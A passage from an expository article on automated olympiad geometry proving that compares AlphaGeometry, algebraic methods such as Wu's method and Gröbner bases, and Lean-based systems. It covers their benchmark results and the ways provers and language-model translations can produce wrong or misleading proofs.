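Some rules still depend on the arrangement of the figure. AlphaGeometry2's proofs list these conditions, for instance that two points are distinct, that the vertices of two triangles are ordered in the same direction (clockwise or counterclockwise), or that one segment is shorter than another. The program checks them numerically in a diagram instead of deriving them from the hypotheses, so the guarantee for these steps depends partly on the diagram.

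### A language model that only proposes

AlphaGeometry's language model can only suggest new points, such as the one that completes a parallelogram. If the point exists, adding it doesn't change the rest of the figure, so anything the engine then proves about the original points is true even without the new one. A bad suggestion can therefore only waste computing time.

The search can therefore include many suggestions that turn out to be useless. AlphaGeometry keeps up to 512 promising sets of added points, generates 32 suggestions for each, and continues for up to 16 rounds. When Trinh and colleagues kept only 8 sets instead of 512, the system still solved 21 of the 30 IMO problems, compared with 25 for the full search.

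The training data also came from the engine. Trinh and colleagues generated nearly a billion random sets of premises, let the engine derive what it could, and extracted 100 million distinct theorems with proofs. In about 9 million of them, the proof needed a point that was not in the theorem's statement. A fairly small network, with 151 million parameters, learned to suggest such points from these examples, without any human proofs.

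A suggestion can also change how the engine approaches a problem. Suppose lines m and n meet at X, and we want to show that X lies on a circle. AlphaGeometry2's language model may suggest a point X′ where m meets the circle. If the engine can prove that X′ also lies on n, then X and X′ are the same point, because two different lines meet only once. Chervonyi and colleagues say this is often much easier than a direct proof, but the original engine could not use this method because it did not allow two names for one point.

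Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, give the language model more freedom. Their system, InternGeometry, lets it propose lemmas as well as points, in up to 200 exchanges with the engine per attempt. The engine tries to prove each lemma and reports the result. Only proved lemmas join the list of known facts, so a false lemma just uses up one exchange. The system did significantly worse when Zhao and colleagues let it add points but not propose lemmas.

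Suggestions can also come from sources other than a language model. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) describes a system that chooses points by hand-written rules of thumb and solves 28 of the 30 problems. Choosing points at random solved 25, as many as AlphaGeometry, but the comparison is loose because the engines and computing time differed.

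### Turning the figure into polynomials

Algebraic provers use equations instead of geometric rules. They assign coordinates to the points, write each hypothesis as a polynomial equation, and test whether these equations imply the equation for the conclusion. The earlier coordinate proof of the USAMO problem works this way, and writing out its divisions shows which figures it excludes.

As before, A is at (0, a), B at (−b, 0), C at (c, 0) and P at (0, −bc/a). Let the circle through A, F and P have the equation

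x² + y² + ux + vy + w = 0,

with u, v and w still unknown.

1. A and P lie on the circle, so a and −bc/a are the roots of y² + vy + w = 0. This gives w = −bc and v = bc/a − a.
2. F is at x = b(bc − a²)/(a² + b²) and y = ab(b + c)/(a² + b²). Substituting F into the circle's equation and multiplying by a² + b² gives b(bc − a²)(u + 2c) = 0. Dividing by b and by bc − a² leaves u = −2c.
3. On the line BC, x² − 2cx − bc = 0, so the midpoint of XY is C, as before.

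In the numerical triangle, where a = 2, b = 1 and c = 2, the circle is x² + y² − 4x − y − 2 = 0. The foot F = (−0.4, 1.2) lies on it, since 0.16 + 1.44 + 1.6 − 1.2 − 2 = 0.

The calculation is valid only if it never divides by zero, which excludes four kinds of figure:

| Divisor | Excluded when | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| a | a = 0 | A lies on the line BC, so there is no triangle |
| b | b = 0 | The angle at B is a right angle, and F and P both coincide with B |
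| bc − a² | a² = bc | The angle at A is a right angle, and F coincides with A |
| a + bc/a | a² = −bc | The angle at B or C is obtuse, and P coincides with A |

The last divisor is easy to overlook. Step 1 treats a and −bc/a as two different roots, which they are only if A and P are different points. In each of the last three cases, two of the points A, F and P coincide, so they do not determine a circle. (The other divisor, a² + b², is zero only if A and B coincide.)

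The word "acute" excludes all four cases, but the calculation does not otherwise need it and also covers most obtuse triangles. The roots in step 3 are c ± √(c(b + c)). When the angle at C is obtuse, c is negative and b + c is positive, so the roots are not real and the circle does not meet the line BC. The equation is still correct, but the points X and Y do not exist.

### Wu's method and Gröbner bases

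The Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün published a general procedure for such calculations in 1978. It arranges the hypotheses so that each one introduces a single new unknown, then removes the unknowns from the conclusion in reverse order. In the example, u comes last. If F has coordinates (p, q), the hypothesis that F lies on the circle is pu + p² + q² + vq + w = 0, and the conclusion is u + 2c = 0. Dividing one by the other would produce fractions with p as the denominator, so the method first multiplies the conclusion by p, a step known as pseudo-division:

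p(u + 2c) = (pu + p² + q² + vq + w) + (2cp − p² − q² − vq − w).

The first bracket is zero by hypothesis, and the second no longer contains u. Using the remaining hypotheses to remove w, v, p and q in the same way leaves a remainder of 0. This proves the conclusion wherever the multipliers are nonzero. The multiplier p is the x-coordinate of F, which is zero exactly when b = 0 or a² = bc. The method therefore produces two of the excluded cases automatically.

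*Proving olympiad geometry theorems on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) traces the non-degeneracy conditions of Wu's method to these multipliers. Not every such condition corresponds to a collapsed figure. *Formalization and Implementation of Algebraic Methods in Geometry* (2012) gives an example from Simpson's theorem in which the condition is only a requirement of the method, and *Automated Generation of Geometric Theorems from Images of Diagrams* (2014) notes that some conditions are unnecessary. A prover may therefore establish a slightly narrower theorem than the true one, but its proof is still sound.

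The Gröbner basis method instead assumes that the conclusion is false and derives a contradiction. If g is the polynomial that should be zero, the method adds the equation 1 − zg = 0, where z is a new unknown. This equation has a solution only if g is not zero. The method then simplifies the whole system into a standard form, its reduced Gröbner basis. If that basis is just {1}, the equations imply 1 = 0, so the conclusion holds. *Computer-assisted proofs of "Kariya's theorem" with computer algebra* (2023) states this test, including the condition that a polynomial in the free coordinates may have to be nonzero.

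The synthetic proof of the USAMO problem ends with a small system of this kind. If X and Y are at x₁ and x₂ on the line BC, the powers of D and B give two hypotheses, and the goal is g = 0:

- h₁ = x₁x₂ + bc = 0
- h₂ = (x₁ + b)(x₂ + b) − b(b + c) = 0
- g = x₁ + x₂ − 2c

Expanding the brackets gives h₂ − h₁ = bg, so 1 = (1 − zg) + (z/b)(h₂ − h₁). If the hypotheses were true and g were not zero, the right-hand side would be 0 for z = 1/g. Dividing by b again requires that the angle at B is not a right angle.

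Wu's method is complete in theory for theorems that consist only of equations, according to *Quantum automated theorem proving* (2026). It does not cover statements such as "E lies between A and B", which need inequalities. The method also treats coordinates as complex numbers, so it can fail to prove a theorem that is true only for real points.

The practical obstacle is that the polynomials can become too large to fit in memory. A polynomial of degree D in K unknowns can have as many coefficients as there are ways to choose D things from D + K. That is 1,001 for degree 4 and 10 unknowns, and about 30 million for degree 10 and 20 unknowns. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) ran the method on a laptop with 16 GB of memory, where it either solved a problem almost immediately or ran out of memory within five minutes.

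### A small program that checks everything

AlphaGeometry's users have to trust all of its rules and the code that applies them. Proof assistants such as Lean require less trust because a small program called the kernel checks every inference in a proof. Any other program, including a language model, may construct the proof. An error outside the kernel can prevent a proof from being accepted, but it cannot make the kernel accept a false one.

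Shen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MechGeo*, use this arrangement for olympiad geometry. A language model plans the proof, splits it into lemmas, and decides which of them to turn into polynomials. To prove that a polynomial q is zero when p₁, …, pₙ are, an outside algebra program looks for multipliers c₁, …, cₙ such that

q = c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + … + cₙpₙ.

Finding the multipliers can be hard, but checking them requires only expanding brackets, as in the identity h₂ − h₁ = bg above. Lean repeats that check itself, so nobody has to trust the algebra program. If the program returned a wrong multiplier, the two sides would not match and Lean would reject the proof.

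Splitting a problem into lemmas also keeps the polynomial systems small. For Problem 1 of the 2008 IMO, a direct translation gives 16 quadratic equations in 22 unknowns. The language model's plan replaced it with eight systems, each with two or three equations in at most 10 unknowns. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the language model, the full system proved 73 of 231 formal statements. It proved 29 without the outside algebra programs, and 19 when Shen and colleagues also removed the tools for turning geometry into polynomials.

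Lean has a placeholder called `sorry` that stands in for a missing proof, much as "clearly" can in an informal proof. Lean accepts it with a warning, so Shen and colleagues use a separate check that rejects any file that contains `sorry` or relies on unapproved axioms.

Formal proofs can be very long even when the informal argument seems obvious. Axiom (2026), a company that builds a general Lean prover, describes one such proof that has 2,054 lines and took 518 minutes to generate. The same prover solved a geometry problem from the Putnam, a US undergraduate contest, without a special geometry engine.

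### Results from 2024 to 2026

Most of these systems have attempted the same two sets of problems. One contains the 30 IMO problems that Trinh and colleagues used. The other contains all 45 IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, which Chervonyi and colleagues split into 50.

| System | Year | Of 30 | Of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gröbner bases | 2024 | 4 | – |
| Wu's method, tested by Trinh and colleagues | 2024 | 10 | – |
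| Wu's method, tested by Sinha and colleagues | 2024 | 15 | – |
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | 2024 | 14 | 14 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine or Wu's method | 2024 | 21 | – |
| AlphaGeometry | 2024 | 25 | 27 |
| AlphaGeometry or Wu's method | 2024 | 27 | – |
| AlphaGeometry2 | 2025 | 30 | 42 |
| SeedGeometry | 2025 | – | 43 |
| InternGeometry | 2025 | – | 44 |
| Average IMO gold medallist | – | 25.9 | 40.9 |

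Wu's method did better in the second test, although Sinha and colleagues allowed only five minutes per problem and Trinh and colleagues had allowed 48 hours. Sinha and colleagues translated the problems by hand into the format of an existing program. The program could not express four of them, and the method solved 15 of the other 26. A prover's score therefore depends heavily on the translation and the software, not only on the method. The 15 included two problems that AlphaGeometry had failed to solve, so the combination solved 27.

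Six of AlphaGeometry2's eight unsolved problems involve inequalities or an unspecified number of points, which its notation could not express. The other two need techniques that its engine lacks, such as inversion, and InternGeometry solved both. InternGeometry solved only one or two more problems than its rivals, a margin too small to rank them with confidence, particularly as it had 256 attempts at each problem and AlphaGeometry2 combined many searches. The difference in training data is much clearer, since InternGeometry used 13,000 examples and AlphaGeometry2 used about 300 million. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) also needed relatively little data, solving 22 of the thirty problems after training on 100,000 examples.

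MechGeo has the strongest guarantee, although InternGeometry's 44 is the highest score in the table. By August 2026, MechGeo had produced kernel-checked proofs of 43 older IMO geometry problems. It proved 29 of them from its own software's translations and the other 14 after experts corrected the formal statements. It also translated and proved Problem 2 of the 2026 IMO. GPT-5.6 Sol, the language model that constructed MechGeo's IMO proofs, also wrote a complete proof of Problem 2 in Cline's test.

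## The errors symbolic provers make, compared with those of language models

Shortly after the 2025 USAMO, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus contrasted the false proofs of language models with the output of two Google DeepMind provers, AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof (which works in Lean). They wrote in *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated* that these provers "can fail to find a proof, but they cannot generate an incorrect proof".

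Davis and Marcus's reason is that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry both write out every step in a formal notation, so a separate program can verify the result. Lean does this for AlphaProof, but AlphaGeometry's proofs normally go through no such check. When AlphaGeometry appeared, the mathematician Floris van Doorn (2024) wrote in *AlphaGeometry*, a chat thread among Lean users, that the system's language was "(semi?-)rigorous" and its proofs informal. Most documented prover failures fit Davis and Marcus's claim, but at least one published AlphaGeometry proof does not.

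### Failures that do not breach soundness

Symbolic provers most often fail by finding no proof. Problem 1 of the 2008 IMO takes a triangle with orthocentre H and draws three circles through H, each centred at the midpoint of a side. Each circle cuts its side's line at two points, and the task is to prove that all six points lie on one circle. Trinh and colleagues split this into two problems, and AlphaGeometry solved only one.

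Sicca, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Newclid*, rebuilt AlphaGeometry's engine and found that the proof needed four added points and two very basic rules that the engine lacked: all points of a circle are equally far from its centre, and the perpendicular bisectors of two non-parallel chords meet at the centre. With the four points but only the old rules, the engine still found no proof. A user who saw only the failed search could not have known whether to add points or rules. For Problem 6 of the 2011 IMO, Sicca and colleagues tried many added points and never found a clear cause of the failure, although AlphaGeometry2 later solved the problem.

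Symbolic provers cannot attempt some problems because their input language cannot express them. The original AlphaGeometry could not use Pythagoras' theorem or work out the third angle of a triangle from the other two. AlphaGeometry2's language covers 88% of recent IMO geometry problems, but Davis and Marcus point out in *AlphaGeometry2* that the IMO never uses many basic geometric ideas. Strong high-school students can therefore solve simple problems that the system cannot state. This failure is harmless unless someone replaces the problem with a similar one that the language can express.

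A wrong translation is more dangerous. In AlphaGeometry's original language, the command for an isosceles triangle records that two sides and two angles are equal. Someone who used it to enter the theorem that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal would immediately get a valid but circular proof, because the conclusion is already among the assumptions. Sicca and colleagues added a version of the command that records only the equal sides.

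Language models increasingly do this translation. Chervonyi and colleagues had Gemini translate the 44 IMO problems that AlphaGeometry2's language can express, and it succeeded on 33. Xiao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *NL2AGBench*, tested ten models on 48 easier problems, and AlphaGeometry could run more than 80% of the best model's translations. But they counted a translation as successful if it ran, so a wrong translation with a provable goal would pass.

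When the goal is false, the user at least gets no proof. In one example from Xiao and colleagues, a model used a command that puts a triangle's right angle at A, then set a right angle at B as the goal. AlphaGeometry froze, probably because it draws a random figure before it starts and tests the goal in it. If the goal is false in that figure, the original version draws another and tries again, with no limit on attempts. Sicca and colleagues set a limit of 10,000.

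A formal statement can also exclude special cases that the original problem includes. *LeanGeo* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a theorem about two circles with centres O₁ and O₂ that meet at K and B. A line through B meets the first circle again at A and the second at C. The theorem states that triangles KO₁O₂ and KAC are similar. The formal version explicitly requires A and B to be different points, a condition that does not appear in the English version. This excludes the case where the line is tangent to the first circle at B, although the theorem still holds there if A is taken to be B. If K = (0, 1), B = (0, −1), O₁ = (−1, 0) and O₂ = (2, 0), then the tangent at B meets the second circle again at C = (3, 2), and each side of triangle KBC is √2 times the matching side of triangle KO₁O₂. The formal theorem is correct but slightly narrower than it could be.

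A proof can also be correct but teach the reader very little. In Problem 1 of the 2000 IMO, two circles meet at M and N, and a line touches them at A and B. The line through M parallel to AB meets the circles again at C and D and meets the lines AN and BN at P and Q. The lines AC and BD meet at E, and the task is to prove that EP = EQ. AlphaGeometry's proof is a list of 44 small deductions about angles and ratios. A person can give the main idea in a few sentences:

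1. Let the line MN meet AB at T. The power of T gives TA² = TM · TN = TB², so T is the midpoint of AB. Since PQ is parallel to AB, M is the midpoint of PQ.
2. Triangles ABE and ABM are congruent, so E is the mirror image of M in AB, and EM is perpendicular to PQ.
3. E therefore lies on the perpendicular bisector of PQ, and EP = EQ.

Song and colleagues' Lean proof follows this outline and names the theorems it uses. They accept that AlphaGeometry's version is logically sound but object that it hides the structure of the argument.

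### Facts taken from a drawing

AlphaGeometry's proof of Problem 2 of the 2009 IMO is the published exception to Davis and Marcus's claim. It adds a point D where two circles meet, but the circles meet at two points, and the program picked one at random without recording which. Sicca and colleagues found that two later steps are false for the other point. The angle equality in step 11 is false for directed angles, and the equality in step 15 is false under any definition of an angle. Because the proof describes D only as a point on both circles, neither step follows from what is written. A language model makes the same kind of mistake when it assumes, without saying so, that a point lies on a particular side of a line.

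The theorem is still true despite the error. D is an added point, so the writer may choose either intersection, and one line specifying the right one would fix the proof. But a reader who chose the wrong intersection would find a false statement in a proof by a program that supposedly cannot produce one.

The cause was a hidden check of whether two triangles have their corners in the same order. The original AlphaGeometry made this check in its random drawing, inside the code that matches rules to points, and left it out of the proof. AlphaGeometry2 and Newclid now list the condition in their proofs, but both still test it only in a drawing.

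Relying on one drawing is safer than it may seem. The order of a triangle's corners does not change when the points move slightly, so the proof covers every figure close to the one drawn. If the construction uses only steps such as midpoints, perpendiculars and intersections of lines, each coordinate is a ratio of polynomials in the free coordinates. An equation that holds in all the nearby figures then holds wherever the construction works, even where the proof's written reasons fail, because a polynomial that is zero throughout a region is zero everywhere. This argument fails when a construction offers a choice, such as between the two intersections of two circles, because an equation can hold for one choice and not the other.

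Problem 3 of the 2021 IMO is harder to fix. It concerns a point D inside a triangle, and AlphaGeometry's language cannot express "inside". If D is outside, the translated assumptions still hold but the conclusion is false. The program redraws the figure until the conclusion holds, so it silently discards the figures that would have exposed the missing condition. Sicca and colleagues conclude that any proof from the translated assumptions would be incorrect, because it would also cover the false case. They say the same of Problem 6 from 2008, where two circles have four common tangents. These tangents meet in pairs at six points, and only one lies on the required circle.

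AlphaGeometry found no proof of either problem, which was therefore the correct result for the statements it had received. AlphaGeometry2 later solved both. Either its translations give more information about the figure or its proofs depend on the diagram checks.

### Faulty rules and software bugs

A false rule would be a much more serious breach of soundness, since it could make false theorems provable. In July 2025, a participant in *AlphaGeometry doesn't have a secure foundation* (2025), another chat thread among Lean users, claimed to have found two such rules. Under one of them, if A, B, P and Q lie on a circle, the angle from PA to PB equals the angle from QA to QB. This can be false for ordinary angles, but it is true for the directed angles that AlphaGeometry uses. Two days later the participant withdrew the claim, having misread the notation, but still objected to checking orientation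 in a drawing. *Euclean* (2026), a paper on translating geometry into Lean, still cites the thread for "documented soundness issues".

The withdrawal does not prove that the other rules are correct. In *The Topological Dual of a Dataset*, Bordg (2026) notes that AlphaGeometry's 75 geometric rules are built into its code as accepted truths, and that nobody has formally proved the engine sound. The program also uses unlisted rules for steps that people tend to overlook. Sicca and colleagues diagrammed how the engine had derived statements from one another and found incorrect or superfluous connections.

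Lean has had errors too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, present in all stable versions up to 4.33.1, that made Lean show a nonsensical short proof of that theorem as correct. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug. LeanGeo has another weakness because it relies on an outside solver, cvc5, for routine facts, and Lean does not yet recheck the solver's reasoning.

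Davis and Marcus's claim is therefore too strong for AlphaGeometry, whose proof of the 2009 problem contains steps that do not follow. It is nearly right for a prover that works in Lean, apart from bugs like this one. It is also right about the usual difference in behaviour, because provers that run out of valid deductions do not normally add invalid ones. But the claim covers only the proof, and a correct proof of the wrong statement is of little use.

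### Language models that write in a checked language

A language model can also write its proof in Lean, which rejects any proof with an invalid step. LeanGeo, released in August 2025, provides 260 proved geometry theorems for such proofs and a test of 122 problems. Song and colleagues gave six models the full list of theorems, instructions for the notation and worked examples.

| Model | Solved on the first attempt | Solved within four attempts |
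|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.2% | 27.1% |
| Grok 4 | 16.4% | 24.6% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 22.1% |
| Claude 4 | 4.9% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 9.0% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.3% | 5.7% |

None of the models solved any of the 62 olympiad-level problems. Most of their geometric ideas could still have been right, because the notation was new to them and one mistake in it makes a whole proof fail. The models in Sultan and colleagues' experiments had similar trouble with an unfamiliar formal language.

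An invented lemma cannot pass unnoticed in Lean. To use a theorem, the model writes a command with the theorem's name and the points it applies to. If no theorem has that name, Lean stops with an error at that line, as with the misnamed theorem about convex hulls. If the model instead states the lemma itself, it must also prove it, which is impossible for a false lemma such as the circumcentre version of Newton's theorem.

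LeanGeo similarly prevents a real theorem from being used outside its conditions. In one of its theorems, a chord AB subtends equal angles at two points C and D on the circle. The conditions include that C and D lie on the same side of AB. When a model applies the theorem, the solver tries to derive every condition from the facts established so far, and adds the conclusion only if it succeeds. The model therefore has to satisfy the same-side condition, which a written proof might simply assume from the figure.

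Song and colleagues saw how much this filters out when they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro 5,000 times to invent a new theorem and prove it. The statement was well formed in 89% of cases, but only 14% of the complete submissions passed. They trained another model on the successful ones, and its first-attempt score on the test rose from 2.5% to 10.9% during reinforcement learning.

Results in formal geometry in 2026 depended heavily on the system. *Euclean* reports that Goedel v2, a prover with 8 billion parameters, proved 13.6% of 177,597 machine-translated geometry problems with one attempt at each, and 15.1% after training on its own successful proofs. MechGeo was tested on different statements, so the results are not directly comparable. But its Lean proofs of older IMO problems, described earlier, show that the 2025 score of zero out of 62 was not a lasting limit on what language models could do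 in a checked language.

### Stopping and continuing

The table compares the usual failure of a language model with the two main ways a prover can disappoint its user.

| | Prover finds no proof | Prover proves the wrong statement | Language model writes a flawed proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error | A rule or an added point is missing | The translation adds a condition or makes the goal easier | A step is invalid or a lemma is invented |
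| Does the output show it? | Yes, there is no proof | No, the proof is correct | Usually not |
| Who can detect it? | Anyone | Someone who can compare the formal statement with the problem | Someone who can check every step |
| Cost to the user | Computing time, and the problem stays unsolved | A false belief that the problem is solved | Hours of checking, or work that depends on a false result |
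| Repair | New rules, more added points or a longer search | A corrected translation and a new proof | A valid argument for the bad step, if there is one |

When a symbolic prover fails, it usually stops because its rules give nothing new, while a language model usually keeps going because it can always produce another token. Some language-model systems of 2026 report that they have no solution, so the difference is smaller than it was when Davis and Marcus wrote.

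Mistranslation is a harder test of this contrast, because the result depends on the kind of mistake. If the translation leaves out a condition that the theorem needs, the formal statement is false, and a sound prover stops. *Euclean* uses a contest problem in which HOW, BOW and DAH are equilateral triangles, WO is 7 and AH is 2. The points D, A and B lie on a line in that order, and the task is to find AB. The first two triangles share the side OW, so HB² = 147. Since A lies between D and B, the angle HAB is 120°, and the law of cosines gives

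AB² + 2 · AB + 4 = 147,

so AB is 11. Without the order of the points, the angle could also be 60°, which would make AB equal to 13. A translator who omitted the order would be asking for a proof that AB is always 11, and no sound prover could give one. The missing proof might lead the user to find the mistake.

If the translation instead adds a condition or makes the goal easier, the prover can still complete a proof. The circle theorem that excludes tangent lines is a mild case, and the isosceles triangle whose equal angles are already assumed is an extreme one. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because a sound prover could derive any conclusion from them. In the isosceles puzzle, assuming that both feet lie inside their sides already implies that AB = AC, so if a translator also records that AB and AC are different, no such triangle exists.

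Mistakes of this sort are common when language models translate. The *Euclean* system translates geometry problems into Lean and repairs each translation until Lean accepts its form. It produced at least one statement accepted by Lean for 768 of 780 competition problems. But when graduate students examined 180 of the harder problems, the first accepted statement matched the original for only 88 (49%). It matched for 3 of the 15 hardest problems.

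Another experiment in the same paper shows that Lean's acceptance of a statement is weak evidence that the translation is faithful. Asking the model to sketch a proof before translating reduced the number of statements Lean accepted from 500 to 480 out of 960. But when human judges compared translations of 30 problems made with and without the sketch, only the one with the sketch was faithful in seven cases, and only the one without it in three. Omitting a condition on the figure often makes a statement easier for Lean to accept.

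These errors also distort the success rates of provers. When the researchers gave 100 of *Euclean*'s statements to Aristotle, a prover from Harmonic, it proved 25 and left 19 undecided. They set aside the other 56 because Aristotle refuted them, they had known counterexamples, or a bad translation had made them trivial. A simple count of proofs would have included the trivial ones as successes. In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu make the same criticism of published results on other Lean tests. They propose checking whether a statement matches its source and has real content, as well as whether the proof is valid.

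A mistranslation is still easier to look for than an invalid step, because it must be in the statement. The formal version of the equilateral-triangle problem has ten assumptions and one conclusion, and a reader who knows the notation can compare them with the English without reading the proof. Shen and colleagues include an automatic check of meaning in MechGeo's translator. Producing several translations also helps. At least one of *Euclean*'s first five was faithful for 73% of the problems, but someone still has to identify it.
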